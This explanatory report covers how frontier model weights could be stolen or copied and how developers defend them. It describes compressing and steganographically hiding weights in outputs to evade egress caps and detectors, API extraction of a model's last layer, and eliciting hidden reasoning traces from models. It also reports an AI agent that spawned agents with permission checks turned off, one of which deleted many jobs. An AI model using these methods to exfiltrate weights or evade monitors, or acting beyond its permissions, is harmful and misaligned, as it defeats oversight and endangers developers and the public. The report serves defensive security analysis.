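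IAPS says building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. Developers are building data centres at a record pace, and IAPS concludes that these sites are not on track to withstand advanced state attacks. A developer that waits until it has a dangerous model to choose its level of physical security may therefore have to run that model in a building designed for a lower level.

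## Can terabytes be stopped at the exit?

A thief who can read the weights on a running server still has to get them out of the building. Their size helps the defender, because a frontier model takes up a terabyte or more, while a typical answer takes up perhaps two kilobytes. A developer can therefore set an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the servers in a given time. A low enough cap would let answers through but make copying out the weights take years, even for a thief who has beaten every other defence.

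One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 926 days over one limited to 100 kilobits per second. The slower connection still carries about a gigabyte a day, roughly 180 million words of plain text, which is plenty for a research team that only needs to read a model's answers.

The upload cap is of little use unless it is physical. An intruder who controls a server can switch off a limit in its software but cannot make a cable carry more than its hardware allows. RAND therefore recommends hardware limits from SL4 upwards. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt described a fuller design, which splits the signal in the outgoing cable and measures it with several independent devices, some made by unusual processes, in case one contains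 a backdoor.

### How much room customers leave for a cap

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limiting output. Some thought it would be incredibly useful without significantly limiting legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm it. Which view is right depends largely on how much text the model has to send out.

Greenblatt expected a developer's best model to produce, over its lifetime, at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its own size. Customers' questions travel inwards, so they don't count towards the cap on outgoing data, and the text a model writes while reasoning can often stay inside. He imagined a future model of 100 terabytes that wrote a short book for everyone on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens. If each token took up a tenth of a bit after compression, the books would fill 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. But an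 experiment with small models compressed text to only somewhat below one bit per token, and at one bit the books would be as large as the model.

He gave the idea a 25% chance of cheaply forcing any thief to get past the building's physical security. He thought there was a 60% chance that compressing and capping outputs would at least be a useful defence. Anthropic has since introduced egress limits.

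A more recent estimate of traffic is less encouraging for public products. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) guess that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a frontier model. That averages 93 megabits per second, more than 900 times the cap of 100 kilobits per second. A cap high enough for all this text would also be high enough for a one-terabyte model to leave in a day.

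A thief who used the whole connection for a day would cut off every customer, so somebody would notice. But a company has to set its cap above average use to handle busy periods. If the cap were two terabytes a day and customers used one, a thief could take a one-terabyte model in a day without displacing any customer traffic.

The developer can set a lower cap on outgoing data if it compresses the model's answers. One way is to keep a copy of a weaker model at each end of the connection. The weaker model can predict much of what the stronger one writes, so the answers need far fewer bits. On real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to about a tenth of its size, which would lengthen a one-day theft to about ten days. Asking the stronger model to rewrite its answers more briefly would lengthen it to about 20 days.

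The same researchers tried a method in which the weak model drafts an answer, then asks the strong one ten yes-or-no questions about it. If this always worked, stealing the weights would take about 250 days. In their tests, the method corrected 23–72% of the weak model's failures on easier problems and 7–38% on harder ones, so it is not ready for customers.

RAND's experts could therefore both be right, but about different uses. A company can set a very low cap on outgoing data for a model that only its own staff use. For a popular public product, a cap mainly gives the company a few days or weeks to notice the thief.

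### Compressing the weights to steal them

A thief can also compress the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports shrinking them by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. The paper assumes that the thief has already compromised a server and reached the unencrypted weights, but is not an insider who could carry out a drive.

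Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but usually by no more than a factor of four, because the compressed model has to answer customers too quickly to allow for slow unpacking. A thief can accept slow unpacking because it happens only once, and can then repair the damage from compression with further training. In the main experiment, this repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. The same repair applied to random weights produced a model that did no better than guessing, so the abilities must have come from the compressed weights.

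In the earlier example, compressing the weights by a factor of 16 would cut the theft from 926 days to about 58, and a factor of 100 would cut it to about nine. These ratios assume that each weight starts at two bytes. If the terabyte file already stores each weight in one byte, the ratios halve, and the theft would take about 116 or 19 days.

The evidence for the lower ratio comes from a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%, fell from 56.5% to 54.9% after compression to 1.15 bits per weight. This made the model about 14 times smaller, not 16. At 28 times smaller, the score fell to 48.4%.

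A model with 7 billion parameters lost much more, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was compressed about 11 times, although Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. The case for compressing models 100 times or more rests on a 70-billion-parameter model whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but the researchers did not test whether the compressed model still worked. They found signs that larger models compress better, but a trillion-parameter model is far outside the range of their experiments. The figure of 58 days is therefore a reasonable warning, while nine days is speculative.

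### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A company can inspect outgoing data and block anything that doesn't look like an answer. The thief would then have to open many customer accounts and use steganography to hide pieces of the weights in harmless-looking answers sent to those accounts.

Brown and colleagues estimated how long this would take for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, roughly the reported size of GPT-4. They assumed that the thief controls 200,000 accounts, each account receives ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of the data can carry hidden information. Under their formula, the theft would take 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. They also assumed a 0.1% chance of detection each day, so compression would raise the chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2% to 83%.

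Assuming that detection rate favors the thief. If the chance of detection were 1% a day, even the compressed theft would succeed only about 15% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they did not account for busier thieves being easier to spot, which matters for someone running 200,000 fake accounts.

Images and audio make the problem much worse because they take up far more data than text. If each account also received one image a day, stealing the compressed weights would take under four days. Adding half an hour of audio would cut that to about four and a half hours. Brown and colleagues suggest putting image and audio generation on separate servers, so that only text has to leave the servers that hold the language model's weights.

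They also tested three defences that alter the weights. One used extra training to make the weights harder to compress, but it increased the difficulty by only 3–10%.

Another test involved regularly changing the model's weights in ways that did not affect its answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. A thief can undo this by converting the pieces to a standard form. Recovering one layer was quick, but recovering the whole model at once was much harder.

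The researchers favour a watermark as a defence, a hidden label that records when and where a copy of the weights was made. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and the label remained readable after further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark cannot stop a theft, but it could show an investigator which server the stolen copy came from.

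### Checking answers by computing them again

Weights hidden in fluent text can pass a simple inspection. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes having a second model flag text that it predicts unusually poorly. A careful thief could still evade this filter by choosing words that look natural. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter test that recomputes the answer to check whether the model would have written it.

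A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated. A starting number, called a seed, determines all the random choices, so a second computer with the same model, question and seed should pick the same tokens. But chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and in the experiments this left about 2% of tokens with more than one plausible choice. A thief who wants to avoid detection has to hide the weights in those choices.

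The company would record every question, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server would recheck a random sample. Rechecking an answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once instead of producing them one by one.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 questions from real conversations. On the largest model, they limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the information that the answers could otherwise carry. At that rate, a one-terabyte theft that would otherwise take about a day would take more than 200 days. A thief who could compress the weights to a sixteenth of their size would need only about 13 days.

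The detector wrongly flagged fewer than one honest token in 10,000. At that rate, an honest answer of 500 tokens could have about a 5% chance of containing a flagged token, assuming the errors are independent. Staff could not investigate every flag, so they would have to look for accounts or servers with too many. Rinberg and colleagues leave it to each company to decide how.

The method also requires that an intruder who controls the main servers does not control the checking server, the records or the choice of sample. It does not cover the physical theft of a drive or side channels, such as a message hidden in the timing of answers. A thief might find questions that leave more tokens open to choice than the ones in the experiments. The experiments did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

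Checking a sample afterwards would not stop a fast thief. If 10,000 servers each sent out a different 100 megabytes, a one-terabyte model could be gone before anyone read the first alert. A company could hold back each answer until it had been checked, but customers would wait longer. An egress limit works better because it slows the theft, giving the checks more chances to catch it.

### Where to set the cap

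RAND's suggested caps become stricter from SL3 to SL4, but not in every respect from SL4 to SL5. At SL3, researchers may run any code on the weights if the total output stays below, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, hardware would limit all network connections combined to perhaps 5% a year, though RAND says more research is needed to set this figure accurately. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network, including data on storage media.

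The table shows how long it would take to steal one terabyte under different caps, assuming the thief could use all the permitted output and each weight takes up two bytes.

| Cap on outgoing data | Uncompressed | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 terabyte per day | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes |
| 100 kilobits per second | 926 days | 58 days | 9 days |
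| 50 gigabytes per month (SL5) | 20 months | 5 weeks | 6 days |
| 5% of the weights per year (SL4) | 20 years | 15 months | 10 weeks |
| 1% of the weights per year (SL3) | 100 years | 6 years | 1 year |

For a model of this size, the monthly allowance at SL5 is twelve times the SL4 cap on network connections. A developer at SL5 would have to meet both limits, since each level includes the measures below it, but the SL5 allowance of 50 gigabytes would be too much on its own if extreme compression works. RAND advises developers to allow for compression by assuming that a thief needs only half a byte per weight, and then adding a large margin for methods not yet discovered. In models that use only some of their parts for each token, the theft of even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous.

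The draft SL5 standard puts a physical cap on data leaving its weight enclaves, the isolated groups of machines that work directly with the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to be low enough to stop a theft even if nobody notices it. This works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and the draft calls for other controls when the model is too small. A company could reduce the data it sends out by removing the model's reasoning from its answers or by combining many results into one. The protected model could also write only the plan for an experiment and leave the detailed work to a weaker model outside the enclave.

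The draft does not say what the cap should be, because that depends on the size of the model and the attackers the company expects. A company would have to decide how long the weights must stay secret and estimate how far a thief could compress them. Protecting the one-terabyte model for three years would require a cap of about 5 kilobits per second if the thief could compress the weights by a factor of 16, or about 850 bits per second if the factor were 100. The lower cap would still allow around 1.5 million words of plain text a day, which is enough for staff to work with text but not with large datasets or detailed records of what happens inside the model.

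The compression ratio is the hardest to choose, because the published tests used small models, and compression methods may improve. A built-in cap that the company can lower but an intruder cannot raise would help.

### The cost to training across several sites

A cap low enough to keep the weights from leaving would also hinder training that is spread over several sites. Each site usually calculates how every weight should change and sends the result to the others, so an uncompressed update contains as many numbers as the model. Sending a one-terabyte update at 100 kilobits per second would take 926 days, and a training run needs many thousands of updates. Even one exchange a day would require more than 900 times that capacity.

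Thiergart and colleagues suggest delivering encrypted drives daily instead. Each site would then have to work for hours without the others' results, and training methods would have to tolerate that delay. A late courier could leave thousands of expensive accelerators idle. Thieves could also steal the drives, although they would need the decryption key to read them.

A developer could avoid these problems by training in one building, but would need enough power, cooling and accelerators there. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether long-distance connections could ever be secure against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If they could, that would be a reason to allow faster links between enclaves. Otherwise, a company that depends on several sites may have to choose between this level of protection and its largest training runs.

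### What a cap on the network cannot stop

A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Someone who copies the weights onto one can walk out with data that would take 926 days to send through the capped cable. Greenblatt would therefore build a data centre with a single entrance, let only people leave, and search and scan them on the way out. He mentions that a thief could still drill through a wall or hide a small robot in the building during construction, but he thinks forcing thieves to try such unusual methods would be a big improvement. Capping the data that leaves this building would not protect a backup stored in another one.

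Small secrets can get through even a very low cap. The 256-bit key to an encrypted copy of the weights takes less than three milliseconds to send at 100 kilobits per second. The additional weights that some companies train to adapt a public model might be 100 megabytes. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that an attacker could send these out in 2.4 hours through a connection sized for a gigabyte of daily traffic.

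An intruder could also leave the weights where they are and use the model on the developer's servers, without its usual monitoring. Greenblatt thinks this could cause huge problems but would probably be much less harmful than a theft, partly because the developer might eventually detect it. The intruder might also train a smaller imitation of the model inside the data centre and send that out instead. This would use many accelerators for some time, so Greenblatt expects it to be very hard to do unnoticed.

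## Does copying through the public interface make theft unnecessary?

Anyone with an account can collect a model's answers and use them to copy it without breaking in. One method, model extraction, uses the answers to calculate some or all of the model's weights. The other, distillation, trains a new model on the answers until it behaves much like the original. The new model has its own weights, and may have far fewer of them.

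RAND scored both in 2024:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

RAND estimated that even a state's top-priority operation had only a 40–60% chance of succeeding with either method. These scores are very uncertain, like RAND's others for AI-specific routes. It is also unclear what counts as success for distillation, since it never produces the original weights.

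### One layer for under $20

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered weights from models that OpenAI offered to customers. They targeted the last layer, which takes the model's internal summary of the text so far (a list of numbers) and multiplies it by a large table of weights to produce a score for every token that could come next.

In OpenAI's ada model, the list had 1,024 numbers, while the vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. Every set of 50,000 scores was therefore a mixture of the same 1,024 columns of the table. Someone who collected scores for several thousand prompts would find that the scores varied in only 1,024 independent directions, which is the length of the list. From those directions they could also work out the table, apart from a change of coordinates that the rest of the model could undo. Customers could work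 out the full sets of scores from the partial information the interface gave them.

Recovering the whole table from ada and a second model, babbage, cost under $20. The researchers also found the length of the list in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger model, and estimated that recovering its table would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features that made this possible.

The method could not recover the rest of the model. The last layer is a single multiplication, but the earlier layers also contain steps that are not simple mixtures of their inputs, so their weights do not show up in the scores in the same way. In a trillion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a list of 16,000 numbers, the last layer's table would contain 3.2 billion weights, or only about 0.3% of the total.

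Imitation has advanced much further since then. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes cheap, accurate copies of embedding models sold by OpenAI and Cohere. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers so that a search engine can compare passages by meaning. The researchers started from BERT, a freely available language model, and trained it to produce the same lists. They also trained a single copy to imitate both companies' models. Embedding models are easy to imitate because each answer contains everything the copy has to reproduce, whereas a chatbot's answer contains the words it produced but little information about how it produced them.

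### Why developers hide the reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These reasoning traces are better training material than the answers because they also include abandoned approaches and corrections. Developers therefore usually give customers only a summary of the traces.

OpenAI tested how much a model's exact reasoning traces help in copying it by training student models on coding and defensive security tasks. Students that saw the exact traces did better than those that saw summaries, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026).

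An imitator can be dangerous without being as capable as the original. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's experiments, distillation passed on dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the answers contained little about either subject, because the student model had learned to reason better in general. The student did not inherit the safeguards that prevent misuse of Claude.

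### The accusations of September 2026

In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the companies have taken billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe this copying, known as distillation, as the core of the companies' development strategy.

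As evidence, the agencies list which American models each company used, roughly when, and for which skills. Moonshot, for example, allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek kept updating its models throughout 2025, so the agencies may have given the wrong end date. Even so, the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the details of their account.

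Anthropic's September report is more specific about scale:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba's campaign alone was more than nine times as large. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool.

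Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought a Chinese model had answered them, and the companies saved exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way.

A large company can afford to collect data on this scale. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 151 billion tokens. Even at $50 per million, the price Fortune (2026) gives for Anthropic's more expensive Fable model, they would cost about $7.6 million. This is within the budget RAND assigns to a standard state operation, but the buyer would still have to pay to train a model on the data.

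None of the six companies immediately responded to the advisory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. DeepSeek had said earlier that it trained its V3 model on web data and did not intentionally use data generated by OpenAI's models, according to Republic World's *US State Dept Orders Global Warning About Alleged AI Thefts by DeepSeek*.

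China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It called distillation a common practice and accused the United States of double standards, because American companies distil Chinese models too. Fortune reports that one US company, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes that model for others to use, whereas the US complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of service. The ministry replied that the terms themselves are unfair, especially those that exclude whole countries.

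In July, before the advisory came out, several outside experts pointed to a lack of evidence that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3, and some stressed the model's technical innovations, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. Anthropic's counts have since strengthened the case that large-scale copying took place. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI has also accused Moonshot of such copying.

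It is much harder to tell how much the copying helped, because counting exchanges doesn't measure how much a company's model improved. Anthropic found in its own tests that fewer exchanges than these could produce significant gains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's low computing costs at least partly to better algorithms, including distillation. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work therefore goes beyond the public evidence.

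### A leak between OpenAI's models

Companies that want a model's reasoning have to get around the summaries. Anthropic says one lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. OpenAI discovered a similar campaign that had begun in early July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the hidden text, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database.

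In October, the security company Xint disclosed a flaw that let reasoning pass from one OpenAI model to another. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the flaw involved a feature that compresses long conversations and stores the result in an encrypted file. Customers cannot read the file, but OpenAI's other models can. Xint got GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning into such a file and had older models, which were more likely to reveal it, output the text.

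OpenAI had already closed a related route in August, after the paper *Stolen Thoughts* showed that weaker models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could be used to reveal the encrypted reasoning of stronger ones. That fix did not cover the compression feature, which OpenAI corrected on October 23, and it paid Xint $6,000. Xint demonstrated a way to collect the material but did not report training a model on it, so its work does not show what an imitator would gain.

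The newest models resist such attempts much better. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's tests of one type of attack, the success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. That would make random attempts nearly useless for collecting training data. But a lab that tried 12,000 different techniques at a success rate of 0.2% would still find about 24 that worked, and it could reuse them until OpenAI noticed. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* therefore combines safeguards in the model with efforts to detect and shut down whole campaigns.

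O'Shei objects that hiding the reasoning harms honest customers, who pay for it and need it to notice when an autonomous system is going wrong. The US agencies suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This would also harm honest customers, because any whom a developer wrongly suspected would get worse answers.

### What a three-month lag is worth

The case for guarding something other than weights is strongest where a rival can soon get a similar model legally. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimates that the best model anyone can download was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026. On that estimate, someone who stole a public model's weights on its release day would gain about three months.

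The lag can be longer for a particular skill. Epoch AI estimated that an earlier open model was four to seven months behind in hacking. A few months can matter a great deal there, because software companies need the time to fix the flaws a new model can find.

The lag is also measured only from the closed model's public release. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open model catches up three months after that. A thief who stole the weights at the start would be nine months ahead of anyone who waited for the open model. If the model made research five times faster, as in Banerjee's hypothetical example, and the thief had enough chips, the thief could do nearly four years of ordinary research in those nine months.

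The short lag may also not last, which weakens it as an argument against guarding weights. If the US agencies are right about how much Chinese companies depend on distillation, better protection against it should make open models fall further behind. Developers who prevent distillation would then have more reason to protect their servers, because the closed weights would be more valuable to a thief.

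### Forty-four ways to learn the methods

A rival could also steal the methods used to train a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes to this know-how, compared with 38 routes to weights in the 2024 report. The six new routes include elicitation (drawing information out of someone in conversation), former employees, and reading over someone's shoulder.

How easy the routes are matters more than how many there are. The experts RAND consulted thought even amateurs could use several of them, such as exposed logins, badly configured systems and former employees. They were most concerned about people, including those who unintentionally say too much at a conference or a party. Some noted that a casual conversation could have given away the idea behind the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based. A company's own coding assistant can also leak methods if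 it has access to all the code and answers a question from someone who should see only part of it.

The evidence is limited. Only 20 experts took part, in May 2025, and they judged each route as feasible or not before RAND converted their answers to a five-point scale. The experts' main conclusion is still plausible because ideas take up much less data than weights.

An attacker's interest in the methods depends on whether it can apply them. A criminal group would gain much more from a finished model, while a rival developer that already trains large models might prefer the methods.

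Guarding the methods does not replace guarding the weights, however. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat their measures as additions to a suitable level of weight security. They allow a company to protect its weights more strictly than its methods if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. At the highest security levels, protecting methods may also disrupt research more than protecting weights does.

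### Which models are worth stealing

People who would protect other things before the weights are mostly right about ordinary public models. Customers can see such a model's answers, imitators can train on them, and a free model may match it within months. Once the developer has reasonable protection against criminals, it will probably delay rivals more by protecting its methods and the model's hidden reasoning than by securing its servers against a state. An imitator may still be weaker than the original, but a company that combines distillation with its own research could catch up.

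If a public model has dangerous abilities, a thief with the weights can remove its safeguards. Distillation passes on some of those abilities, but less reliably and only after more training. Securing the weights therefore matters more for such a model than for an ordinary product, at least until a freely available model can do the same things.

Limiting access to selected customers makes distillation harder but does not rule it out. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which was open to the public. But outsiders had gained access to a Mythos model through a vendor, and a more ambitious group could have saved the model's answers to train another model.

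Those who prioritize protecting the weights are right about a model that the developer uses only internally, especially one that speeds up AI research. Outsiders can't see the model's answers to train a copy on them, and they have no free equivalent to download. If they stole the weights, they could use the model at once, without the expensive training run they would still need if they stole only the methods.

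## Which defences are in place, and what do they leave open?

Outsiders cannot distil a model that a developer keeps to itself, so whether they can get it depends on the developer's security. Some public statements about that security are stronger evidence than others. A commitment is a promise about future security, such as stronger protection for more dangerous models. A described control is a defence that the company says it already uses. An outside check is a test that an independent party runs and reports. Developers have published many commitments and fewer descriptions of controls. No published outside check appears to show how well any leading developer protects its weights.

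### What Anthropic says it uses

Anthropic has described its defences in unusual detail. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and does not correspond to RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports more than 100 new security controls. Most were standard good practice, and Anthropic considered only the limits on outgoing data unusual and experimental.

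Those limits were preliminary. Anthropic expected them to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to take the weights out unnoticed, which implies they were not yet that low. As a side benefit, setting the limits required staff to work out what data was leaving the company's systems and why.

Anthropic also said that its employees' devices run only approved programs, and that an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. About 5.2% of Anthropic's staff worked on security or related jobs, just inside the 5–10% that its own standard called for.

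Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 listed ten controls. For example, holders of powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even if the login is valid, and technical rules stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the protected area. These controls depend on one another. Without a cap on outgoing data, a thief with a one-hour login could send 450 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, nearly half of a one-terabyte model.

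In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and fewer people and programs have standing access to the systems that hold weights. In October 2024 Anthropic had planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to the weights, but the 2026 update reports only a reduction and does not give the number of accounts that still have it.

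Monitoring is also incomplete. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's latest risk report, describes an employee whose AI use nobody was logging. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, that agent started others with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic noticed only when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, apparently by mistake, which a careful thief would avoid doing. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but its monitoring still misses some employees and some work on such clusters.

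Copies of the weights also sit on other companies' machines, since Anthropic sells its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval for access. This commitment is even harder for an outsider to verify because it concerns other companies' security.

### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

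Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, activists, corporate spies and some insiders. It also covers broad state-sponsored attacks that don't target Anthropic specifically. It is not meant to stop states that do target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders".

Anthropic defines that last term as anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. This would include an ordinary researcher with a grudge, not just a trained spy. The company uses two-person approval to control these people, but does not claim to be protected against them. It widened this exclusion in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control.

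RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, including those who work with the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 falls short of SL3 on this point, which fits press reports that rated the company at level 3 or slightly below.

Anthropic's reason for leaving states out of the attackers it aims to stop has changed. In 2025 it expected tests to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm a state could already do, so it considered protection against states unnecessary. By February 2026 it said that stopping them would take more investment in security than it had made so far. According to rud.is, Anthropic added in August that no frontier developer currently meets that standard.

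The August report also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that is stronger than anything Anthropic has released. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic was also less confident than before in its assessment of the model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) argues that theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and that ASL-3 is not enough to protect it.

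This objection is strong because an unreleased model is the one a state has most reason to steal. Anthropic's recommendation of roughly SL4 also covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to invent new biological weapons, but the company won't promise to reach that level unilaterally. Its concern about competitors explains that choice but doesn't reduce the risk to Model 2.

Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, rud.is reports, because new computing power is coming online at providers whose security varies and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. The company also expects stealing the weights to become more tempting as it makes its models harder to misuse or distil through the public interface.

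### Plans that may finish too late

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals that the company sets, grades itself on and can change. One goal was to prototype its main work under extreme security, including air-gapped operation. In May 2026 the company moved the deadline from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on more basic improvements. It had already come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

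In October it reported that the prototype was ready. It had mainly tested how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and had not focused on matching physical security. It now plans to run some inference in isolated environments "in the near future". A second prototype checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. This check is related to the recomputation tests that can expose weights hidden in answers.

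Anthropic's larger goal is to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centres to that list, because it is building more of its own. But in the same roadmap, Anthropic says its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, it will have such a model months before it completes the improvements. The SL5 Task Force's timetable has the same problem.

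### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to having adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. For a "Critical" model, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. This matters because a model can be stolen before anyone outside the company knows it exists. But the thresholds are defined by what a model can do, not by which attackers its security has to stop, so an outsider can't easily translate them into RAND's levels.

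In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on managing security risks. The company says that the document shows how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice, and that its older framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

Many of the specific controls OpenAI has described became public after something went wrong. They include a waiting period for new software packages and stronger isolation for the environments where it tests models. For its Astra model, OpenAI says automated monitors read the model's reasoning wherever it works as an agent, including during training, and alert a security team that can interrupt the model. This monitoring protects against a model that tries to steal its own weights, but does much less against a person who copies the files without using the model.

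Google DeepMind's tiered framework sets a target level of security for each dangerous capability, but readers can't tell from it which controls are running today or how well they work.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 promised to limit access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. It also promised to prevent theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which lets Meta decide how much protection it can afford. xAI, now part of SpaceX, said in its risk framework of August 2025 that its security was good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Like Anthropic, xAI did not claim that it could stop states.

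The five companies' statements are hard to compare because they cover different things. Anthropic says which attackers it has in mind and names its main controls. xAI names a type of attacker, while OpenAI's thresholds refer to a type of model. A customer or regulator could not work out from these documents which company would hold out longest against a given thief.

### Who checks

Anthropic says outside auditors examined the early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but it has not published their reports. It also holds several security certificates that required audits, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Such certificates are useful evidence that a company manages its security in an orderly way. However, the Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used standards, including these two, and found that the most common ones were not designed for training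 AI models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also provides for an outside reviewer to assess, roughly once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures. The review does not cover whether the procedures worked, so a company could pass it and still have weak security.

In the second, more thorough check, an outside expert gets a nearly complete copy of a risk report and publishes an opinion on the report's reasoning. This review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model can automate AI research. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees the company, can also request a review at any time.

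The press reports about OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest thing to a public assessment result, but readers don't know who carried out the assessments, which systems they covered or whether the assessors tried to break in.

### What governments and standards bodies ask for

Few rules on weight security are binding, and none of those below requires a developer to withstand a determined state.

| Rule or proposal | Is it binding? | Attackers in view |
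|---|---|---|
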